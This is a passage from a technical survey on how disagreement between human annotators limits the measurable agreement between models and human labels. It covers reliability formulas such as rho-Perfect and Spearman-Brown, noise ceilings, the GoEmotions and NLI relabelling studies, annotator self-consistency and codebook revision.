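The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every item has the same number of ratings, which is often false. In the street study, the median photograph had five ratings, but 16 photographs shown to everyone had about 64 each. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of computer models of meaning, had between 8 and 20 ratings per item. It repeatedly drew eight ratings per item, estimated the reliability each time and averaged the results. The reliabilities ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, which imply limits of 0.85 to 0.92. The method is sound, but each draw ignores more than half the ratings for the items that have the most.

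Cumlin (2026), in *RHO-PERFECT*, proposed a formula that uses all the ratings. The measure, ρ-Perfect, estimates a perfect predictor's correlation with the average ratings, and lets both the number of ratings and the amount of disagreement differ between items. Let $V$ be the variance of the items' average ratings. Part of $V$ is real variation between items, and the rest is noise left over from averaging a limited number of ratings. If item $i$ has $m_i$ ratings with sample variance $s_i^2$, the noise in its average has an estimated variance of $s_i^2/m_i$. Averaging this over all $n$ items and subtracting it from $V$ gives

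$$\rho\text{-Perfect} = \sqrt{\frac{V - N}{V}}, \qquad N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i^2}{m_i}$$

For example, suppose the average ratings have a variance of 0.50. Half the items have four ratings each, with a variance of 0.8, and the other half have twenty, with a variance of 1.2. Dividing each variance by the number of ratings gives a noise of 0.20 for the first group and 0.06 for the second, or 0.13 on average, so the limit is $\sqrt{0.37/0.50}$, about 0.86. A researcher who treated every item as having twelve ratings with a variance of 1.0 would overestimate the limit as about 0.91.

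Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. With equal panels, the formula reduces to one that Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derived for ratings of audio and video quality.

The average ratings from two similar panels should correlate at the square of ρ-Perfect, because both averages contain noise. Cumlin used this relationship to check the estimate. Knowing of no public dataset that two panels had rated, Cumlin split single panels in half, estimated ρ-Perfect from one half and compared its square with the actual correlation between the halves.

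| Dataset | ρ-Perfect squared, split by annotator | Actual correlation | ρ-Perfect squared, split by rating | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech quality) | 0.798 | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.734 | 0.728 | 0.710 | 0.701 |
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 0.258 | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| MERP (emotion in music) | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.478 | 0.502 |

The estimates are close, except for SOMOS when all of an annotator's ratings went into the same half. Each half contains only about half the ratings, so these figures understate the reliability of the full datasets. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the limit against all the ratings would be about 0.94 for BVCC and 0.67 for SOMOS. On MovieLens, films had between 5 and 583 ratings. A standard reliability measure that assumes every film has the same number of ratings gave 0.898 for half the data, but the halves correlated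 at only 0.728.

The test can't detect errors that both halves share. Cumlin reports that, for any given item, the covariance between the two halves' averages was zero to within $10^{-18}$. He treats this as evidence that the errors are independent, but real ratings are very unlikely to produce a covariance that close to zero. The result more likely reflects how the covariance was calculated.

### Separating model error from rating noise

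Cumlin then used ρ-Perfect to examine DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how people will rate the quality of a speech recording. The test data were 2,500 clips from the NISQA dataset, each with five ratings. The last column shows the model's correlation divided by the limit, which is Spearman's correction.

| Clips | Model's correlation | Limit | Correlation corrected for rating noise |
|---|---|---|---|
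| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| Bursty distortions | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

If the model had predicted the shared values for bursty distortions as well as it did overall, it would have scored about 0.92 × 0.70, or 0.64. Noisier ratings therefore account for the drop from 0.87 to 0.64, and worse predictions for the drop from 0.64 to 0.39. More ratings would help with the first drop, but reducing the second would require a better model.

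### When the formula fails

As with category labels, ratings look more reliable than they are if the annotators discussed the items. Suppose annotators' ratings correlate at 0.25, but 0.10 of that comes from errors that arose in their discussion and that no model could predict. A perfect predictor would correlate at 0.61 with the average of five annotators, instead of the 0.79 the formula gives. Adding annotators to the discussion could not raise this above 0.77, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. Uto also notes that shared biases can put the real limit below the estimate.

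If the whole annotator population shares a bias, such as a tendency to rate long replies as more helpful, that bias is part of the shared value $t$, and a model can learn it. The limit on agreement still holds, but the ratings partly measure length.

A model can also exceed the limit if its errors correlate with those of the particular annotators who supplied the test ratings. In the simplest case, a model that had memorised the panel's average ratings during training would correlate perfectly with them, however noisy they were. A score above the limit may therefore mean that test data leaked into the model's training. It can also be due to chance, because the limit applies to expected agreement, and the agreement measured on a small sample can be higher.

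The formula still holds for a narrow range of items, but the limit it gives is misleading for a set with a different range. Suppose the shared values have a variance of 1 and individual errors a variance of 3, which gives a correlation of 0.25 between annotators. If a researcher keeps only items whose shared values are half as spread out, the variance of those values falls to 0.25. The limit against the average of five annotators then falls from 0.79 to 0.54, even though the annotators' errors are no larger. Clean speech clips may have a low limit partly for this reason, if they all sound about equally good.

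Pieper and Voran also derive a limit for mean squared error, which doesn't have this problem. A perfect predictor's expected squared error is the average error variance divided by the number of ratings. In this example it is 3/5, or 0.6, for both the wide and narrow sets of items.

### The noise ceiling from neuroscience

Some studies of LLM judges use a different estimate, from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, published in 2014, describes software for comparing models with brain activity. The software scores a model by correlating its predictions with each person's data, then averaging the correlations. The "noise ceiling" is the score the true model would get, and the software estimates a lower and an upper bound for it. For the lower bound, it correlates each person's data with the average of everyone else's, which is itself noisy. For the upper bound,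 it includes the person's own data in that average.

With five annotators whose ratings correlate at 0.25, these bounds are about 0.38 and 0.63, and a perfect predictor would correlate with single annotators at 0.50. The estimate works because both it and the model's score are measured against one annotator at a time.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, borrowed the idea of an upper bound to test 11 LLMs on 20 datasets. They scored each model against the annotators' combined ratings, and set the upper bound at the average correlation between a single annotator and those combined ratings. A model without a single annotator's noise can exceed that average. For ratings of computer-written recipes, the upper bound was 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.78. Bavaresco and colleagues say that models may exceed the bounds because the bounds are estimates, but better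 estimates would still measure how well a single annotator does, not the highest score a model can reach.

The combined ratings also include the single annotator's own rating. In the simple model of shared values and errors, the annotator correlates with the panel at $\sqrt{\rho_1/\rho_k}$, while a perfect predictor correlates with it at $\sqrt{\rho_k}$. For a panel of three, the annotator's correlation is lower than the perfect predictor's if annotators correlate with each other at more than 0.25, and higher if they correlate at less. The annotator's correlation can therefore be too low or too high to serve as an "upper bound".

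Two of the translation datasets, each with three professional translators per item, probably show both cases. Krippendorff's alpha gives a rough estimate of $\rho_1$. For English–German, alpha was 0.50, so an annotator should correlate at 0.82 with the panel's average and a perfect predictor at 0.87. The reported upper bound was 0.81. For Chinese–English, alpha was only 0.09, which gives 0.63 for an annotator and 0.48 for a perfect predictor. The reported upper bound was 0.62. GPT-4o's correlation there was 0.54, above the estimated limit of 0.48, so alpha may understate the reliability of the panel's average. That would happen if some translators were consistently stricter than others, which lowers alpha but need not change how the average ranks the translations.

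*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the correlation between one annotator's ratings and the average of the others' as the level a typical person reaches, and the square root of the panel's reliability as the level an ideal model could reach.

The gap between a single annotator's correlation with the consensus and the limit for a model is widest for large panels. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used recordings of English learners that about 80 trained annotators had rated for fluency. A single annotator correlated at 0.62 with the consensus, while a scoring system that combined measures of speech timing with an LLM's judgement reached 0.82. With so many annotators, the consensus had a reliability of 0.979, so the limit was 0.99. The system had passed the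 "single-human ceiling", but disagreement between annotators explained almost none of its remaining shortfall from a perfect correlation.

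## Estimating the limit from a few labels per item

The limit for category labels depends on the share of people who would choose the most popular label for each item, and a few annotators give only a rough estimate of that share. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, notes that most benchmarks collect three to five labels per item and very few have 50 or more. With only three to five labels per item, the obvious estimate, which averages the largest vote share on each item over the dataset, is too high.

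### Why the raw estimate is too high

Suppose opinion on an item is evenly divided between two labels, so no model will match a randomly chosen annotator more than half the time on average. Three annotators will all agree by chance a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the largest vote share averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3, or 75%. With five annotators, it averages about 69%.

The raw estimate is never too low on average, because the largest vote share on an item is at least as big as the share for the truly most popular label, and that label's share is correct on average. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) worked out in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* how quickly this upward bias shrinks when there are two labels. On items with a clear majority, it shrinks at least in proportion to the number of annotators. On evenly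 divided items, it shrinks only with the square root of that number, so halving the bias takes four times as many annotators.

The two invented datasets from the section on category labels show the effect. In both, two random annotators agree 68% of the time.

| Labels per item | Raw estimate, evenly divided item | Raw estimate, 80/20 dataset | Raw estimate, mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
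| 5 | 68.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 80.1% | 75.9% |
| 50 | 55.6% | 80.0% | 71.6% |
| True limit | 50.0% | 80.0% | 68.0% |

With three labels per item, the raw estimate is 84% for both datasets, which is higher than any limit that 68% agreement allows. For yes-or-no questions, the raw estimate from three labels always equals $(1+A)/2$, where $A$ is percent agreement, so it contains no information beyond $A$. Percent agreement doesn't have this upward bias, because any two of an item's labels are a fair sample of how two people would answer. A researcher with three labels per item therefore learns more from the range of possible limits, 68% to 80%, than from the raw estimate.

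*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposed using vote shares to estimate the unavoidable error, which is 100% minus the limit. It acknowledged the bias, but its bound on that bias was very weak. For 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, the bound was 0.557, although the unavoidable error can't exceed 0.5 when there are two possible labels. Ushio and colleagues lowered the bound to 0.003 by using the fact that the best model made almost no errors on those images, so few of them could be close calls.

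### The unavoidable error on GoEmotions

For *GoEmotions*, Demszky et al. (2020) assigned three annotators to each online comment and added two more if no two of them had agreed on an emotion. At least three annotators agreed on a label for only 31% of the comments. Demszky et al. concluded that their model's scores left "much room for improvement", but whether that is true depends on the limit that annotator disagreement places on those scores.

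Inoshita tried to measure how much of a classifier's error on these comments is unavoidable for any model. The answer depends on how researchers score the classifier. They can compare its prediction with the label from one random annotator or with the majority vote of the annotators who happened to label the comment. If the classifier gives a probability for every label, they can compare those probabilities with the whole label distribution. Each method has its own limit, and Inoshita's main results use a random annotator, with the 28 labels merged into seven classes.

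Inoshita compared the raw estimate with two corrected ones. One correction, NSB, is a Bayesian method for very small samples. The other learns from the whole dataset how comments tend to divide annotators. It sorts the comments into eight overlapping groups, one centred on each of the seven classes and one for comments that split opinion, and uses those groups to interpret the few labels on each comment. For example, if comments with two votes for joy and one for surprise usually belong to the group that splits opinion, the method doesn't take two thirds as the share of people who would choose joy.

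Inoshita also tested these methods on simulated datasets of 2,000 items, for which the true unavoidable error was known.

| Method | Simulated, 3 labels per item | Simulated, 5 labels per item | GoEmotions, seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vote shares | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.258 |
| Learned groups | 0.262 | 0.264 | 0.379 |
| NSB | 0.325 | 0.301 | 0.391 |
| True value | 0.261 | 0.261 | unknown |

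The method with learned groups did best in the simulation, but the simulated data followed the same kind of model that the method assumes. When Inoshita merged the GoEmotions labels into four classes instead of seven, this method's estimate fell outside the range between the other two methods' estimates. Inoshita therefore reports a range from 0.258 to 0.391, which puts the limit between about 61% and 74%.

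An ordinary confidence interval doesn't reflect this uncertainty. In 100 simulated datasets, the 95% intervals around the raw and NSB estimates never contained the true value. More items would narrow the intervals but leave them centred on the wrong value.

Some of these methods estimate the limit through entropy, a measure of how divided opinion is:

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

Entropy is zero when everyone chooses the same label and one bit when two labels are equally popular. Fano's inequality turns it into a minimum error rate $e$. With $K$ possible labels,

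$$H \le h(e) + e\log_2(K-1)$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a two-way split between $e$ and $1-e$. For the 60/40 reply about the elegant paragraph, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and with two labels the inequality gives the exact unavoidable error of 40%. If the codebook had a third label that nobody chose, the inequality would guarantee an error of only 22%, although the real figure would still be 40%. Inoshita accordingly treats Fano's inequality as a cross-check on the direct calculation from $\max p$. It doesn't escape the problem of small samples either, because a few labels make opinion look less divided than it is. Seven equally popular labels have an entropy of 2.8 bits, but the votes of three annotators can't show more than 1.6.

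### Separating the annotators

The study's main classifier failed to match a random annotator on 38.8% of comments. If the unavoidable error is 25.8%, about two thirds of those failures were unavoidable. If it is 39.1%, the classifier did slightly better than the best possible model, which suggests that the 39.1% estimate is too high.

Using the same labels to estimate the limit and to score models can also mislead. On evenly divided items, the majority vote of three annotators matches their own labels 75% of the time but a fourth annotator's only 50% of the time. Inoshita therefore split the annotators of each comment into two groups, using one to estimate the limit and the other to score the classifier.

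This split leaves even fewer labels for estimating the limit, an average of 2.3 per comment, so the raw estimate of the unavoidable error falls further, to about 0.20. But the split also lets us estimate the limit from below, because one group's majority vote is itself a prediction and on average can't match the other group's labels more often than the best possible model would. In the 80/20 dataset with five labels per item, the majority vote of four annotators matches the fifth annotator's label 73.8% of the time, if ties are broken at random. The raw estimate is 81.4%, and the true limit of 80% lies between the two.

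### Disagreement deconvolution

Some annotators would label the same item differently if they saw it again. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to separate this inconsistency from stable differences of opinion. They judged models against each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they labelled the item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

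The method relies on items that the same person labelled twice. On a yes-or-no question, suppose an annotator departs from their primary label with probability $f$. Two of their labels then differ with probability $r = 2f(1-f)$, so

$$f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Gordon and colleagues applied this to Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments that annotators marked as toxic or not, which includes about 100,000 repeat labels. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies that a share $f$ = 17.6% of the labels were not primary. If $p$ is the observed share of "toxic" labels, the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is $(p-f)/(1-2f)$, so a 60/40 split becomes about 65/35.

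The correction changed the limit on accuracy substantially for only one of four other datasets.

| Task | Limit against labels as given | Limit against primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of news articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small images | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in context | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The large change for news credibility is also among the least certain. That dataset has no repeat labels, so Gordon and colleagues predicted each person's answers from those of similar annotators and treated the prediction errors as inconsistency. For adult content, where they could try both methods, they estimated that 22.6% of labels were inconsistent using this method and 5.4% using repeat labels. The news study also had only 50 articles, although 26 people rated each one.

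For toxicity, Gordon and colleagues reported a best possible ROC AUC of 0.73, down from a perfect 1.0 on a standard test set. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random toxic example above a random non-toxic one. They calculated the best possible score with an imaginary classifier that always gives each comment's majority label, which maximises accuracy but not ROC AUC. This classifier treats a comment that 55% of people call toxic the same as one that 95% do, so a model could score higher by ranking the second above the first. The classifier doesn't set a limit for recall either, which is the share of toxic labels that a model finds. One model they tested had a recall of 0.499, slightly above the "highest possible" 0.494.

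Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same Jigsaw comment at least three times, taking that person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The correction moved the accuracy estimate only 27% of the way towards the value calculated from these primary labels. It doesn't address the bias from having few annotators, because the same labels determine both the majority and how many people agree with it.

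Gordon and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who changes their mind hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A fact-checker may focus on different parts of an article at each reading and have good reasons for both answers, but the correction treats one of them as noise.

### The GoEmotions result after removing noise

Inoshita adapted this approach to GoEmotions in 2026, without using repeat labels. The adapted model assumes that each annotator sometimes gives an arbitrary label, and estimates how often by comparing that person's labels with what the other labels would predict. GoEmotions has too few labels per comment for the model to reliably distinguish arbitrary labels from honest disagreement. In a simulation with the same number of annotators per comment, 21% of labels were arbitrary, but the model estimated 37.5%. It needed about 15 labels per item to separate arbitrary labels from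 disagreement.

For the main classifier, the estimated share of errors that were unavoidable ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the correction for few labels and on whether Inoshita removed noise. Across other random splits and settings, the lowest estimate was 0.34. Inoshita accepted only claims that held under the least favourable of these choices. The only claim that did was that at least about a third of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is unavoidable.

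That claim is weak because, with seven classes, it only rules out matching a random annotator on more than about 87% of comments, and the classifier managed 61%. It is also more cautious than necessary for a model scored against the existing labels. A model can't predict careless labels any better than honest disagreement, so both count toward the lowest possible error against those labels. The raw estimate of 0.258 is already a cautious figure for that error, and it implies that roughly two thirds of the classifier's error is unavoidable. The claim of one third describes what would remain if annotators stopped making careless errors.

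Three other classifiers trained for the task, one of them considerably larger, had error rates between 38.2% and 41.9%. Inoshita takes this as a sign that a larger model doesn't get past the limit. But the classifiers may have similar error rates because they were trained on the same labels. The only LLM tested, GPT-4o-mini, did much worse, with an error rate of 52.6%.

The results for other tasks also depend on how much disagreement is noise. Inoshita's estimates of the unavoidable error ranged from 0.206 to 0.261 on an irony dataset, compared with 0.173 to 0.212 for offensive language. With noise removed, the estimates were almost identical, at 0.139 for irony and 0.137 for offensive language. Irony may divide people no more than offensiveness does, even if annotators label it less consistently, but this is hard to establish with about five labels per item.

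### A second panel

The most direct test is to have a second, independent panel label the same items under the same instructions and measure how often the two consensus labels match. If both panels come from the same population, this agreement rate is a lower bound on the limit for matching a panel's vote. The reasoning is the same as in the section on category labels, with a panel's vote in place of one person's label. When there are only two possible labels, the earlier formula also gives an upper bound.

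In the 80/20 dataset, two panels of three would agree on 81.4% of items, which implies that the best possible model would match a panel's vote between 81.4% and 89.6% of the time. The true limit is the top of that range. In the mixed dataset, the panels would agree on only 68% of items, which is also the true limit, so adding a second panel makes it possible to distinguish the two datasets.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, ran this test on WordSim-353, a collection of word pairs on which Hill and colleagues thought models had little room left to improve. They recruited two new panels, each with 13 ratings per pair. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.574 between single ratings but 0.940 between the panels' averages. They calculated a reliability of 0.950 for the original ratings, which implies a limit of about 0.97 on a model's correlation with them. The best model in 2015 reached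 0.713, so its performance was not limited by disagreement between annotators.

For average ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts such results without a second panel, and it was accurate here. Wong and Paritosh know of no similar formula for majority votes and leave the question open. Repeating the annotation works for any kind of label but requires a second set of annotators. Wong and Paritosh also tried simulating a second panel by resampling the existing ratings, which worked well with 13 ratings per pair. With three labels per item it would work badly, because three annotators who agreed by chance would agree again in every resample.

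Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) made a much larger comparison in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* They used SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI, in which annotators judge whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second. They selected the pairs whose official label only three of the five original annotators had chosen, and collected 100 new labels for each. The new majority differed from the official label on 25% of the selected SNLI pairs and 32% of the selected MNLI pairs. A model that always gave the new majority's answer would therefore match the official labels on only 75% and 68% of these pairs.

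In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators said the first implied the second, but 93 of the 100 new ones said it neither implied nor contradicted it. If the new figures are right, five random annotators would produce the original majority only about three times in a thousand, though a set of 10,000 pairs can easily contain a few such cases by chance. Even if every label with stronger support is correct, the changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of MNLI's.

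A smaller study, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), repeated the labelling for a version of the task that replaces the first sentence with an image. The majority vote of five new annotators matched the original label for 83% of contradictions, 69% of implications and 71% of neutral cases. Each item originally had only one label, so these figures compare a single label with a five-person vote and don't show how often two five-person votes would match.

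A single extra annotator is cheaper than a second panel. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert labelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers and matched the crowd's majority vote on 88.3% of them. A perfect model must do at least as well as the expert on average, so, allowing for the small sample, the limit for matching the vote is probably no lower than about 82%. The expert's result doesn't show how much higher the limit might be.

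If the second panel differs from the first in who the annotators are or what they see, the comparison also measures that difference. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) reports that some WordSim-353 pairs, including Maradona with football and Arafat with peace, scored high in the original study and very low when new annotators rated them almost 20 years later. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) proposes a version of kappa for such cases that measures agreement between annotators from different panels. If this agreement is lower than the agreement within each panel, the panels probably aren't interchangeable.

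An estimate of the unavoidable error can be misleading if it uses labels that were collected differently from the ones the model has to match, as happened with CIFAR-10. The dataset's creators searched the internet for pictures of each class, shrank them, and then had people remove the mislabelled ones. The annotators who later supplied about 50 labels per image had to choose the class themselves from the shrunken picture. Ushio and colleagues point out that this second task was harder and produced more disagreement. When they used the later labels to estimate the unavoidable error on the original ones, the estimate was higher than the error rate of an existing model.

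## Why annotators disagree, and which disagreement can be removed

The right remedy depends on why annotators disagree. The people who labelled CIFAR-10's low-resolution images disagreed partly because the images had lost detail. Higher-resolution images would probably have reduced the disagreement, but showing the same images to more people would not. Adding annotators can raise the limit on how well a model can match a panel's consensus, but not on how well it can match a single annotator. Better instructions or more informative items can raise both limits.

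### Five causes of disagreement

The simplest cause is carelessness. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators reconstructed arguments with unstated premises in political tweets. One annotator sometimes did valid work, but at other times wrote off-topic reconstructions for several tweets in a row. The researchers left this annotator out of the final round. They could see the lapses, which labels alone might have hidden, because annotators had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion.

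Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found what looks like the same problem among crowd workers. They took texts from two political science studies and selected those on which 13 language models agreed most. On these texts, subject experts agreed with each other 93% of the time, but crowd workers using the same codebook agreed only 60% of the time. Lack of training may explain some of the difference. With 60% agreement, a crowd worker would have given the most common answer roughly 70% of the time. If workers' mistakes were independent, a vote of nine workers would give that answer about 90% of the time. Better instructions do little for people who aren't reading them, but adding annotators raises the limit on how closely a model can match the consensus.

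Careful annotators can also share a concept but apply different thresholds. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators gave the same answer on 62% of items when judging whether a text was stigmatising. In the next round, a newcomer replaced one of them, and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. At those rates, all three could have agreed on at most 58% of items, even if they had ranked the texts identically from least to most stigmatising. Different thresholds therefore account for much, but not all, of the disagreement.

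Worked examples of borderline cases can bring annotators' thresholds closer together, which raises both limits. A larger panel also makes the consensus easier to match, because one unusually lenient member has less influence on the vote. Neither remedy is obviously right if the thresholds reflect lasting differences between groups of people.

When a codebook is underspecified, annotators have to invent their own rules. One label Nakamura and colleagues tested was "emotive rhetoric" in parliamentary speeches. In one speech, a minister praises a colleague's "distinguished record" of campaigning for local health services. The codebook listed strong language without a clear emotional appeal as borderline, but didn't say how to label it. The three annotators, who were the paper's authors, agreed with each other on only 53% of the texts, and alpha was slightly below zero. A rule about routine parliamentary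 courtesies would probably settle cases like the minister's praise, whereas adding annotators would only show which improvised rule was most popular.

When annotators lack context, even a perfect codebook may not settle the answer. They can't see the paragraph that the reply about the elegant paragraph refers to, for example. Nakamura and colleagues used messages that candidates sent to voters in a laboratory election. One candidate wrote that this was the best they could do, and that anyone offering more would have to sacrifice themselves, "which they won't". Whether this attacks an opponent depends on what the opponent had promised. If annotators guess and split evenly, neither a bigger panel nor a better definition of negative campaigning will make the label predictable. Researchers can supply the missing context. They can also let annotators answer "can't tell", which may raise agreement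 but leaves the original question unanswered.

Finally, some items support more than one reading even when annotators have all the relevant information. One party manifesto says that nobody needs a safety net unless the health system has become a highwire act, with families in danger of falling off. This could be a moral accusation or just a vivid criticism of policy. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement" for such cases, because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Adding annotators won't make the vote predictable if opinion is evenly divided. Instructions can raise the limit only by choosing one reading in advance.

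### Telling the causes apart

Labels alone often don't show why annotators disagree, so some researchers also ask for explanations. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence implied another and explained their answers. They often disagreed because they were judging different parts of the sentence. If the sentence were "the old bridge collapsed last night", one person might check whether the bridge collapsed and another whether it happened at night. In about 13% of cases, annotators gave the same label but understood the text differently.

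*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2026) reports cases in which annotators chose different labels but gave similar explanations. A clearer boundary between the labels might resolve these disagreements, since the annotators seem to understand the text the same way.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) uses explanations to separate mistakes from reasonable differences. Annotators relabelled 500 items and explained each label, then judged whether each pairing of a label with its explanation was valid. An explanation judged invalid suggests a mistake, while two different labels with valid explanations suggest that the item supports both. The procedure takes a lot of work, since annotators wrote 1,933 explanations and made 7,732 judgements for the 500 items. GPT-4 was the best automated system at finding the errors, but it did worse than people.

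Without explanations, experts may not agree on why annotators disagree. In *Consistency is Key*, two researchers classified items as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. Their kappa was 0.47 for items about whether one sentence implied another, but 0.02 for items about whether a phrase referred to something. Even after they resolved their differences, their categories did not predict how often other annotators agreed.

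### People who contradict themselves

The main experiment in *Consistency is Key* tested whether people agree with their own earlier labels. Abercrombie and colleagues recruited American crowd workers to label 50 items for each of four tasks, then had them label the same items again two weeks later. The sixteen people who completed all the labeling repeated their earlier answer only 74.2% of the time on average.

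| Task | Two different annotators agree | Same annotator agrees after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Annotators disagreed with each other on 33.3% of items and with their own earlier answers on 25.8%. Most of the disagreement on these items would therefore remain even if every annotator were a copy of one typical member. Even the most consistent annotator repeated only 81.5% of their answers, so the inconsistency wasn't due to a few bad workers.

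Self-agreement also limits how well a model of one person can match their labels. If someone's two labels for an item are independent draws from the answers they might give, the formula for yes-or-no questions applies to that person. With the 74.4% self-agreement found for offensive language, even a perfect model of each annotator would match their labels between 74.4% and 84.9% of the time. If people remembered some of their first answers, the true limit could be lower.

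The experiment used only items that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so self-agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary dataset. But a 2023 study of hate speech by some of the same researchers found a similar rate, 74.5%, over a comparable interval. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers, two annotators each unknowingly relabelled 80 items. One kept 61 of their labels (76%) and the other kept 67 (84%).

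Researchers rarely measure how often annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 language-processing papers and found only 56 that reported it. Over half of those were about machine translation.

Some changes in an annotator's labels are systematic. In the study of rhetorical contrasts, one of the two annotators called 5.6% of items from recent papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the annotator's threshold seems to have shifted between batches. If so, averaging more of that person's labels from one day wouldn't correct the shift.

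Annotators may also learn as they work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people identify techniques of social influence before and after a long period of annotation. Each annotator's later labels agreed with their own earlier ones at an average alpha of 0.44, while alpha between annotators was about 0.32 both times. Experts were more consistent with themselves (0.51) than non-experts (0.39). The paper points out that perfect consistency would have meant that nobody's judgement had improved.

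In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts a second time. Their new ratings correlated at 0.678 with each other, more than either annotator's new ratings did with their own old ones. But the researchers had chosen many of these texts because the first ratings were far apart. If some of that difference was accidental, the second ratings would tend to be closer even if the annotators had learned nothing.

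### Revising a codebook

Nakamura and colleagues tested how much a better codebook could help with one label. Annotators read 100 passages of advice to American presidents during Cold War crises and decided whether each was mainly about an adversary's domestic politics and resolve or about military matters. Many passages mixed the two. In one, an official discusses diplomatic steps to stabilise the border between Angola and Zaire, along with foreign military aid to an Angolan rebel group.

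With the first codebook, alpha among the three annotators was about 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues then revised it, describing the new version as having clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. The same three annotators and 13 language models relabelled the same passages, and alpha among the annotators rose to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the annotators. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because they struggled to follow the longer instructions.

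The revision raised the limit as well as the measured agreement. Under the first codebook, pairs of annotators agreed on 64% of passages. Under the revised one, the alpha of 0.64 corresponds to roughly 82% agreement if the two labels remained about equally common. Under the usual assumption that annotators are independent and come from one population, the limit on how often a model can match one annotator rose from between 64% and 76% to between 82% and 90%.

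The three annotators had already seen the passages, and one of them had written the new codebook, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Models also agreed more with the annotators. Practice can't directly explain this, but more consistent human labels would raise agreement even if the models' own labels were no better. The researchers also randomly assigned some crowd workers to the revised codebook, and report that it improved their labelling.

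It is less clear which change to the codebook helped. In the paper's appendix, the two versions have almost the same definition, rules and guidance for mixed cases, and the main addition is four example passages with their correct labels. Either the examples produced most of the improvement or the appendix doesn't show the original codebook as the annotators saw it. In a separate test, Nakamura and colleagues gave seven models the instructions with different parts included or left out. Explicit classification rules helped most, but raised agreement with people by only about three percentage points. The much larger gain for the Cold War passages comes from a single label that started with one of the lowest alphas in the study, so other codebooks may not improve as much.

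### Splitting and merging categories

Another remedy is to split a vague question into parts. In the sycophancy pilot by Li and colleagues, annotators judged the three conditions separately. Alpha was 0.46 for whether the user had expressed a view, 0.64 for whether the reply moved towards it, and 0.72 for whether that made the reply less sound. A fixed rule then combined the three answers into a final label, which had an alpha of 0.67.

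The final label was more reliable than the first condition because disagreement about one condition often doesn't change the final label. If two annotators disagree about whether the user expressed a view but both think the reply was sound, both will call it "not sycophantic". Splitting the label into conditions also shows which part of the codebook to revise, and here the definition of a user's view needs the most work.

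The pilot doesn't show that splitting the question raised agreement, because nobody labelled the same 48 items with a single question about sycophancy. Real conversations would probably also be harder to label than items written to fit the three conditions.

Researchers can instead merge categories that annotators struggle to tell apart. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied what chatbots do when a user challenges an answer. They used four categories, according to whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. They then merged the first two into "keep" and the last two into "drop".

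| | Four categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|
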